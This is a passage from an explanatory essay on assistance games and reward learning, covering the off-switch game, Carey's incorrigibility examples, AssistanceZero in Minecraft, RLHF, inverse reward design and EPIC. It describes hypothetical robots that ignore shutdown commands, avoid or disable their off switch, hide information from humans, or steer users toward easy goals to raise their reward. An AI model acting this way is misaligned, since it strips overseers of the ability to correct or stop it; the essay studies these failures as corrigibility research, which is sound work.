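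People tend to be more careful when more is at stake, so a fixed error rate is a crude model of them. In the paper's model, the human allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the human makes the wrong choice about 12% of the time when the stakes are 10 and about 45% of the time when they are 1.

When the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting becomes

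Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

The slope measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value. The first term grows when the robot is less certain and the human is more discerning. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random.

A robot that does not wait may be behaving well. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has a clear task and the toddler is a poor judge of it.

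Making every robot very unsure of itself can make robots wait when they would do better to act. Suppose the evidence about the papers justifies a probability of 0.95 that acting is right, the human errs 20% of the time, and the designer forces the robot to believe 0.6. The robot waits because it values waiting at 4 and acting at 2. At a probability of 0.95, waiting is worth 7.5 and acting is worth 9, so waiting loses 1.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the method on a capable, general-purpose system.

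### When the robot's model is wrong

All of this assumes that the robot has described the problem correctly. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objected that people need an off switch most when the robot has described it incorrectly. "Incorrigible" is the field's word for a system that resists correction. The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported Carey's research, which illustrated the objection with a single typing error.

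In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows which and gives the robot orders. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human orders, and it ignores a command to shut down for the same reason. In 5% of games, the risky action is worth −50 and the robot takes it anyway. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the game is worth about −1 on average.

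The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but it has no doubts about the sign.

Carey then tried some repairs. Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown commands raises the value of the game to 0.9, because the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys. This fails if the robot can avoid situations where the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes properly working robots shut down too. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing leaves it indifferent, so even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing the button's parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

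One reply is that the robot should also be uncertain about the sign. It would then treat an order to take the safe action as evidence of a mistake in its own code. Carey answered that the robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that nobody can compute with beliefs about all possible worlds and values.

Smitha Milli, another of CHAI's doctoral students, had proposed a different safeguard in 2017 with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether its model predicts those orders. If the model fails, the robot defers from then on. Carey found a counterexample here too, in which the robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the trial and then performs the bad version indefinitely.

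Carey is right that the theorem guarantees little, but that doesn't justify going back to a fixed reward function. A robot that treated its reward function as certain would have no reason to obey the button even if its code were correct. Carey suggested adding a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when much of the rest of the system is broken, and thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within the CIRL framework. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, still cites Carey's warning in its discussion of corrigibility.

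### When the robot has learned all it can

Another difficulty is that as a robot keeps learning about the family, it moves down the table toward the bottom row, where it has no reason to wait. After ten years in the house, it may always act without waiting for anyone.

If the robot's confidence is justified, this does little harm, because the robot will do what the family would have chosen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added that the family may still know facts the robot does not. A robot can understand exactly how much people value their passports without knowing there is one in the box. As long as the robot allows for that possibility, waiting still has some value.

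If the confidence is not justified, the family is in the same position as the human in Carey's example. A robot that has given the true θ a probability of zero cannot learn it, however long it watches. Whether deference fades safely therefore depends on whether the robot's starting assumptions included the true θ, which the off-switch theorem assumes they did.

"The Off-Switch Game" itself raises a harder version of the objection. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather information and then decide. Suppose the robot could read the papers and judge them without error. Disabling the switch and reading them is then worth 6, while waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. The family is better off if the robot's judgement is as good as it thinks, but if it isn't, they can no longer correct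 the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not solve this, but suggested looking for robot policies that work with many kinds of human.

Later versions of the game mostly show its limits. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends a signal about their preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate what they want. When the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. This agrees with the table but doesn't show that uncertainty is enough.

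*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that both players know the state of the world, and gives each of them separate observations of it. Even a careful human can then make mistakes for lack of information, and these affect the robot's calculation in the same way as careless mistakes. If the human is wrong 30% of the time because they can't see what the robot sees, and the robot is 95% sure of the right decision, it has no reason to wait for the human's.

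The robot's actions can also affect what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines interference as an action that gives the human a less informative signal about the state than some other action would. A software assistant that hid error messages while installing a program would fit the definition.

### Reading actions as hints

As a student, Fisac worked on the coordination problem that the first paper left open. A human who teaches doesn't help a robot that expects a demonstration, so each needs some idea of how the other is thinking. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), which Fisac wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others, addresses this by pairing a *pedagogic* human, who chooses actions partly for what they reveal, with a *pragmatic* robot, which interprets them on that basis.

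Nine years later, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac at Princeton showed in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) what can go wrong when a robot is not pragmatic. In their example, a human and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

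A literal robot assumes that the human is just building efficiently. Someone who wants the wide shape must place a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block and will choose the side half the time. A block at the side doubles the odds of the wide shape, so a robot that started with a 20% probability for that shape raises it to one-third. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape even if the human wants the wide one. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes the tall shape. Whenever the robot's starting probability for the wide shape is below one-third, the human cannot get that shape built.

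The pragmatic robot reasons one step further. A human who wanted the tall shape and anticipated the robot's reaction would have put a block on top, because only the tall shape has one there. A block at the side must therefore mean the wide shape. If the human is ideally rational, the robot becomes certain after one move, whatever it believed before.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this reasoning gives the best possible result whenever every goal has a distinct signal that the human can send without penalty. The computing time then grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions. Many real tasks will not meet this condition, because in ordinary speech and behaviour the same action often fits several goals.

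The pragmatic robot also depends on people choosing actions that signal what they want. If someone wants the tall shape but idly places the side block first, the robot will complete the wide one. Earlier critics had warned that pragmatic robots are sensitive to wrong assumptions about whether people are teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more strongly to what people do, and so gives them more control. This is a good answer for people who have had time to learn how their robot reacts, but a weaker one for first-time users.

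By the standard set earlier, this is about as clear a case of carried research as possible. The 2026 paper has the same question, method and vocabulary as the 2017 paper, and Fisac co-wrote both.

### Humans who do not know what they want

In the original game, the human knows θ exactly. As an intern at CHAI in the summer of 2017, Lawrence Chan studied what happens when the human does not. Chan later recalled that Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, had thought of the project and suggested it.

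*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a robot helping a person who is still learning what they like. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, as a gambler might choose among slot machines. In the assistive version, the human suggests an option, the robot takes that option or another, and the human sees the payoff. The human's early suggestions are partly guesses. For example, someone who has never tried durian, a fruit that people tend to love or hate, may leave it off the shopping list. If the robot treats that as a settled preference, it will never buy durian, and the person won't find out whether they like it.

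The main theorem shows that a robot that ignores the human's learning can prevent it, and the pair may then do badly however long they play. The paper also offers a remedy for some cases. The robot tries out options on the human's behalf, at a rate that falls slowly enough for every option to be tested properly.

Chan has since criticized the paper in *summarizing and reviewing my earliest ml research paper 7*. Chan still defends the idea that people learn their preferences by experience, but worries that its setting was too simple to be interesting and says it was far from obvious how to build the idea into a working algorithm.

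Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT has returned to the problem using language models. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces open-universe assistance games, which replace the single fixed θ with a set of plain-language goals that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. For example, a shopper may ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and mention only when asked that it must contain no dairy. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies.

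Nobody can solve this game exactly, because the number of possible goals is unlimited. Ma and colleagues instead use a language model for each step of the reasoning, in a method called GOOD:

1. After each round of dialogue, the model proposes new sets of goals that would explain what the user has said, and revises the existing ones.
2. It removes sets that no longer look likely or relevant.
3. It compares the remaining sets in pairs and judges which is more likely. The winner of a comparison gets two points for a win and the loser two for a loss, with different scoring for ties. A set that wins three comparisons and loses one has six points against two, for an estimated success rate of 75%.
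4. The assistant acts on the sets that score high enough, and may ask the user about the others.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. They report that it matched users' wishes better than assistants that did not track goals explicitly. Language models simulated the users and judged the results, although the team checked those judgements against human ones. A person can also read the list of goals and see what the assistant has got wrong.

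The method drops much of the original theory, however, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that it finds the best solution or settles on the right goals. Their definition of reward also creates a new problem. In the original game, θ is fixed, so the robot cannot gain by changing what the human wants. Their reward counts satisfied goals, and conversation can change those goals, so an assistant that maximized the reward might do well by talking the user into several easy ones. Hadfield-Menell brought the question from Berkeley to MIT, but the method is almost entirely new.

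### An assistant that plays Minecraft

Work on assistance games also continued at Berkeley. The 2020 paper "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning" had ten authors, including Russell, Dragan, Abbeel and three people on CHAI's alumni list: Rohin Shah, Michael Dennis and Chan. One of its results is that if the human's behavior is fixed, finding the best assistant reduces to solving a POMDP for the assistant alone.

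*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) built directly on that result. It aimed to show that the game could be solved when the human might want almost anything, whereas earlier studies had limited the human to fewer than 20 possible goals. All eight authors, including Russell and Dragan, listed Berkeley as their affiliation, and an Open Philanthropy grant to CHAI paid for some of the work.

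They ran their test in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A human and an assistant build a house together, but only the human sees the blueprint. The building space has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and there are ten types of block, including air. Each placement or removal that brings the building closer to the blueprint earns a point, and each mistake loses one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, but houses have walls and roofs, so an assistant can infer a lot from a few blocks.

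Laidlaw and colleagues first needed a model of how people build. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of which included a skilled human assistant. Programs trained only to earn points were much too fast, finishing about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for people. Programs trained only to imitate the recordings predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and after 20 minutes the best of them had finished 71% of a house, compared with 95% for people. A combination of imitation and planning came close to human speed and still predicted people's actions fairly well.

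When trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant built only 7% of the house, even after careful tuning. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any.

AssistanceZero separates predicting what the human wants from choosing how to act. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate the result of each move from the rules of the game, but an assistant isn't given the blueprint and can't calculate what the human will do next. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict both, and the search uses those predictions to compare actions. When tested with the same simulated human as PPO, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house.

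They then compared it with two assistants trained more like today's commercial ones. One predicted what the human would do next, as coding autocomplete does, and the other also learned to imitate the skilled human assistant. The results below are for the human model that combined imitation and planning.

| Assistant | House finished | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
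| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built a house once for practice and then built the same house four more times: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Players were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and a player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

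This is strong evidence that assistance games can be solved on a much larger scale than before, but weaker evidence that they beat the methods companies use. The imitating assistant had only nine recorded sessions of a human assistant to learn from, while AssistanceZero practised extensively in a simulation that contained the blueprint and could score every move. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test RLHF, although it is the method they hope assistance games will replace. RLHF would have required people to compare the assistant's actions, and the researchers argued, reasonably, that nobody can say whether a single step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

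Russell's group has also kept working on the theory. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a 2026 conference paper by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, gives the first learning algorithms with proven efficiency for assistance games that the same two players play many times.

### Whether companies use it

Researchers outside the companies say that today's language models are not trained with assistance games. Ma and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that the games "have not yet been applied to modern LLM agents" (language models that carry out tasks). Laidlaw and colleagues left training language models this way to future work.

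Chan, now at METR, gave the bluntest account in *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*. Assistance games "never really saw much traction", Chan wrote, and by 2022 the default was RLHF, which was much cruder than CIRL. RLHF had no human acting alongside the machine and did not explicitly allow for people being unsure of their own preferences. Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful even as theory.

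None of these researchers speaks for a frontier lab, and companies do not publish everything about how they train their models, so some may use assistance games without saying so. Chan has also left the line of work being judged. AssistanceZero weakens the claim that the games are too hard for complicated settings, although building a house in Minecraft is still far simpler than most of what people ask a language model to do.

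The companies almost certainly know about assistance games. Abbeel listed OpenAI as one of his affiliations on the off-switch paper in 2016, and both Shah and Dennis went on to Google DeepMind. But only the two professors, Hadfield-Menell and Fisac, have visibly kept developing the idea since leaving Berkeley.

It might also be hard to recognize when a company is using assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how one could train a language model in an assistance game. The messages in a chat are the actions, and a written description of a task takes the place of θ. A second language model is given the task and plays the user, and a third judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. For coding, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the program must pass. Scoring the assistant on the whole conversation gives it a reason to ask questions early. Because the judge is also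 given the real task, fooling the user doesn't raise the assistant's score, though fooling the judge still might. A company that trained a coding model on hidden tests, with a simulated user to answer its questions, would be doing much of this whether or not anyone there called it an assistance game.

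## Reward learning before and after it reached companies

While assistance games stayed mostly in universities, companies trained their language models with RLHF, which asks people only to choose between outputs.

### From choices to scores

Suppose the household robot offers to cook fish or pasta, and its reward model gives fish a score of 2 and pasta a score of 1. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts these scores into the probability that a parent picks the fish:

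P(fish) = exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73

For any two options with scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability of choosing the first is

P(first) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts who will win.

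Engineers fit the scores by minimizing a loss. For each comparison, the loss is −log of the probability the model assigned to the parent's choice. With scores of 2 for fish and 1 for pasta, the loss is 0.31 if the parent picks fish and 1.31 if the parent picks pasta, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. If the parent picks fish eight times out of ten, the total loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is log 4, or about 1.39, because the model then gives fish a probability of 80%. In practice, the reward model is a neural network that takes a whole answer or clip as input, so it can also score answers and clips that nobody has compared.

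The formula cannot distinguish a weak preference from a disagreement. If six members of a family of ten always want fish and the other four always want pasta, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all ten were nearly indifferent and each picked fish 60% of the time.

People also make mistakes, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. If a model scores one option 10 points above another and the person picks the lower one by mistake, this assumption reduces the loss from 10 to about 3, so one careless answer does less damage.

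### From scores to behaviour

Christiano and colleagues used the method to train programs that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The system chose pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked a person which was better. The person could also call them equal or decline to compare them.
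3. The system refitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents that learned from 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On Atari, which was harder, agents trained with 5,500 human comparisons improved at most of the seven games but failed to beat the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

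The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on endlessly. The agent was maximizing a reward model that had learned only part of what made play good.

Language model training adds a restraint. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers first fine-tune a model on good examples, which gives them a reference model, π_ref. They then collect people's comparisons of its answers, fit a reward model *r*, and look for a policy π that maximizes

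E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

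Suppose the reference model suggests fish and pasta equally often, and the reward model again scores them 2 and 1. With β = 1, the trained model suggests fish 73% of the time. With β = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.99%. A lower β makes the trained model follow the reward model's scores more closely, which helps when the scores are accurate but also amplifies their errors. Reward models are most reliable on answers similar to those people compared, which is a good reason not to let the trained model move too far from the reference model.

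For a real chatbot, *Z*(*x*) is a sum with a term for every possible answer, which is too many to compute, so engineers have usually approximated the best policy with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that did badly in the Minecraft experiment.

### Earlier work at universities

By 2017, researchers had been training machines on human feedback for years. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) presented TAMER, a system from the University of Texas at Austin. A trainer watches the agent and rewards or punishes it. The agent learns to predict these judgements and can then take the action with the highest predicted reward. According to course slides from the university, it can ignore later rewards because the trainer already has the long-term effects in mind. For example, a parent might praise a robot for opening the fridge because that is a step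 towards dinner.

Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead of grades. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as 2012 and 2014 papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues. The way Christiano's group asked for feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. Fern also worked on the digital assistant model that preceded assistance games.

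The earlier methods relied on features researchers chose by hand, and Akrour's team asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which let them collect about 100 times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. They described their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks.

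University researchers had also applied human feedback to text. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Khanh Nguyen, who earned a doctorate at the University of Maryland, worked on reinforcement learning from human ratings for text generation before joining the center as a postdoc.

At Berkeley, Dorsa Sadigh was also working on comparisons. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied how a robot should choose its questions. If 95 of 100 equally plausible reward functions for a self-driving car predict that the passenger will prefer the first of two routes, the passenger's answer will probably eliminate only five. A question that splits them evenly eliminates 50 whatever the answer. The real method works with a continuous range of reward functions and reduces the weight of unlikely ones. It also designs new driving situations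 to ask about instead of choosing from existing clips. In a driving simulation, it learned faster than methods that did not choose or design their questions this way, and the team then tried it with real people.

The two 2017 papers appeared about a month apart, in June and July, and Christiano and colleagues do not cite Sadigh's work. They selected questions by training several reward models and asking about the clips on which the models disagreed most. This was cruder than Sadigh's method, and on some tasks it did worse than picking clips at random. The two groups therefore seem to have developed their methods independently.

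Sadigh's line of research continued at universities. Erdem Bıyık, a former student from the Stanford group, gave talks on learning people's preferences in 2022–23, according to Russell.

### Who wrote the 2017 paper

Six people wrote "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences": Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind, and Tom Brown, who gave no affiliation. None of them is on CHAI's alumni list. CHAI had been open for only ten months when the paper came out, so it could hardly have trained anyone from start to finish.

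Christiano's Berkeley doctorate was in theoretical computer science. The thesis, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017), studies services that learn from their users when some of the users lie. For example, a merchant might pay for good reviews, and an algorithm designed to recommend well-reviewed merchants would then achieve its objective while harming honest customers. Christiano proved that honest users can do nearly as well as if they had known who the other honest users were and pooled their data. Umesh Vazirani chaired the thesis committee, which also included Peter Bartlett and Anil Aswani but no CHAI faculty.

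The merchant's trick is close to reward hacking, so Christiano's doctoral work was fairly close to alignment in spirit. But he had been writing about training AI on human evaluations since 2015, before either the thesis or CHAI. After his doctorate, he did alignment research at OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

Leike finished a thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, at the Australian National University in November 2016 (Leike, 2016). The notice for a talk at Cambridge, *General Reinforcement Learning*, describes Leike as a student working with Marcus Hutter. The talk was about AIXI, a theoretical agent that is as general as possible, and its focus would "not be on practical algorithms". Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had also studied under Hutter and submitted the resulting thesis at the University of Lugano (Legg, 2008). At least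 two of the six authors therefore had the same doctoral supervisor, who worked on general theories of intelligence.

The 2017 paper cites none of these three theses. Its authors may have learned how to think about feedback and agents during their doctorates, but there is no documented case of them carrying a method from a thesis into RLHF. Other people published the closest precedents.

Alignment groups had some connection with the work. Christiano and colleagues called their method a specific instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can act only by stating preferences. This comes near the end of their review of related work, after they describe the methods they built on, so it reads more as an observation than as a statement of the idea's origin. They also cited Bostrom and Russell on the danger of AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values. For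 a better way to choose questions, they pointed to a 2016 workshop paper that Leike wrote with David Krueger, who later founded the Cambridge group.

The main complication is that the Future of Humanity Institute may have influenced Leike's choice of problem after his doctorate. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, lists him as affiliated with the institute, though with a Google email address. Filan describes Christiano as a research associate there in 2021, but that is little evidence of whether he was affiliated in 2017.

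Students in alignment groups did not invent RLHF or take it to companies, but it is reasonable to say that people who led or worked at these groups helped persuade the inventors that the problem mattered. The companies supplied the computing power and paid contractors to make most of the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run with 5,000 comparisons cost only about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage.

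### What the alignment groups added

In November 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues asked in *Inverse Reward Design* what a robot should do with a reward function that its designer has written badly. All five were at Berkeley, and CHAI helped fund the work. They proposed treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

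In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps contain grass and dirt but no lava, so the engineer leaves it out of the reward. When the robot later comes to lava, it may drive straight through if it takes the written reward literally.

The robot should instead ask which true rewards would have led a sensible engineer to write this one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent a reward function by a list of weights, *w*, one for each feature of the world. The probability of each possible true reward is

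P(*w* | written reward, training maps) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w* · φ) / *Z*(*w*).

P(*w*) is the prior probability that *w* is the true reward. φ is the average set of features, such as time spent on grass, that the written reward produces on the training maps, so *w* · φ is how good that behaviour would be if *w* were the true reward. A higher β means a more careful designer. *Z*(*w*) sums the same exponential term over every reward function the designer could have written.

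Suppose the engineer could have written only two reward functions, one that penalizes grass and one that ignores it. If grass matters, the first produces behaviour worth 5 and the second produces behaviour worth 3. If it doesn't, the values are 4 and 5, because avoiding grass wastes time. With β = 1, the engineer writes the penalty with probability 0.88 if grass matters and 0.27 if it doesn't. A robot that starts with even odds and sees the penalty should be 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or 77%, sure that grass matters.

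The robot learns nothing about lava from maps that contain none. Possible true rewards that differ only in their weight on lava give the same result on those maps, so if they were equally likely before, they remain equally likely, and the robot's beliefs reflect its uncertainty about lava.

The robot still needs a rule for acting on this uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut across the lava is worth 6 if lava is harmless and −2 if it is not, while a detour is worth 1 either way. The shortcut has the higher average, 2, so a robot that maximizes the average drives over the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

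In their simulations, the robot avoided lava much more often than one that took the reward literally. It did so even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each square of the map. The task was harder for both robots when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The experiments used simulated designers and simple maps, so they do not show how well the method handles the mistakes real engineers make. The cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that were good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the key to solving this would be to ask the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that approach.

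RLHF's KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, safe or not, while inverse reward design is meant to identify the risky ones. That would be more useful, but it requires solving a planning problem for each reward function considered, which is far harder with a language model than with a robot on a small map.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) then put many kinds of feedback into one framework. A demonstration, a comparison, a push on the robot's arm and a press of the off switch can all count as choices. A parent who pushes the arm away from the cat, for example, has chosen to do so rather than leave the arm alone. If people are more likely to choose options with higher rewards, each choice is evidence about the reward. The Bradley–Terry model is the case with two options, and inverse reward design treats writing a reward function as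 another choice. The framework could help a robot combine several kinds of feedback, provided the person's other options are known.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Researchers usually check a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. This can miss serious errors. Suppose a family prefers fish to pasta and pasta to cat casserole, but their robot wrongly learns that casserole comes second. If fish is available in every test, the robot will always cook fish and the tests won't reveal the error. When there is no fish, it will cook the casserole instead of pasta.

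*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for comparing reward functions directly. This is difficult because two reward functions can look different but make the same behaviour optimal. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which gives each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. These additions largely cancel along any route, leaving an amount that depends only on the starting state.

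EPIC first removes the shaping by converting each reward *R* into a standard form:

*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)].

The capital letters *S*, *A* and *S*′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves, and converts it into a distance:

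*D* = √((1 − ρ)/2).

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a correlation of −1 gives 1.

For example, suppose a robot can be in the hall or the kitchen, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Reward A gives one point for each step that ends in the kitchen. Reward B adds shaping to Reward A, with a potential of 2 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall.

| Move | Reward A | Reward B | Standard form of both |
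|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The rewards would be 0.38 apart if we compared their raw columns, but their EPIC distance is 0. This is correct because a robot maximizing either reward would go to the kitchen and stay there. *STARC* (2023) generalizes the approach and gives an equivalent method, which is to scale both standard forms to the same size and take half the distance between them.

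Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing the wrong reward, even in an environment where nobody has tested it:

loss ≤ 16*K*‖*R*‖*D* / (1 − γ).

‖*R*‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and *K* is larger when the chosen set of moves underweights moves that the best policies make. The guarantee can be very loose. With 10 states, four actions and all moves weighted equally, *K* could be as high as 400. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1 with a typical size of 0.5, no agent can lose more than 10 points, and the formula gives a tighter limit than that only when *D* is below about 0.0003. EPIC is more useful as a practical measure. In experiments, it predicted how well agents trained on a learned reward would do, without the need to train them first. But it needs a reference reward for comparison, and the true reward is unknown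 for most real tasks.

EPIC was a joint project of researchers at Berkeley, DeepMind and OpenAI. Adam Gleave listed both Berkeley and DeepMind as affiliations, and the FAR AI profile *Adam Gleave* mentions that he worked at DeepMind alongside Leike. His coauthors were Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Legg at DeepMind, and Leike, by then at OpenAI. Legg and Leike, who had coauthored the 2017 paper, were now working on evaluating learned rewards with two CHAI students, Gleave and Dennis, and the head of CHAI, Russell. The affiliations don't show whether the idea came from the university or the companies.

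### Critics of a method already in use

By 2023, alignment groups were studying RLHF largely as critics. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) had 32 authors. Seven were at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, including Hadfield-Menell, four each were at Berkeley and Cambridge, and one was at NYU. Half the authors were thus at institutions with an alignment group, though not all necessarily belonged to it. Three others, Sadigh, Bıyık and Thomas Krendl Gilbert, are on CHAI's alumni list. None of the 32 gave a frontier lab as an affiliation.

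The survey also called on companies to disclose details of how they use RLHF, so that outsiders could audit their systems. Its argument was partly consistent with the view of RLHF's inventors. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Christiano, one of them, described RLHF in 2023 as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems.

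One weakness of the method is that a reward model can learn the wrong thing even when people answer correctly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that current approaches often learn what merely correlates with people's choices instead of what causes them. If the parents' favourite dinners all happened to come on blue plates, the robot might learn to buy blue plates. CHAI students also studied whom to ask. Russell's report for 2022–23 lists papers by Rachel Freedman and colleagues on learning rewards from several teachers and from people with specialized knowledge.

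### A shortcut from Stanford

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) came from Stanford in 2023, from researchers outside the alignment groups. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that engineers could skip the separate reward model. The formula for the best policy gives the policy in terms of the reward, but one can also turn it round:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).

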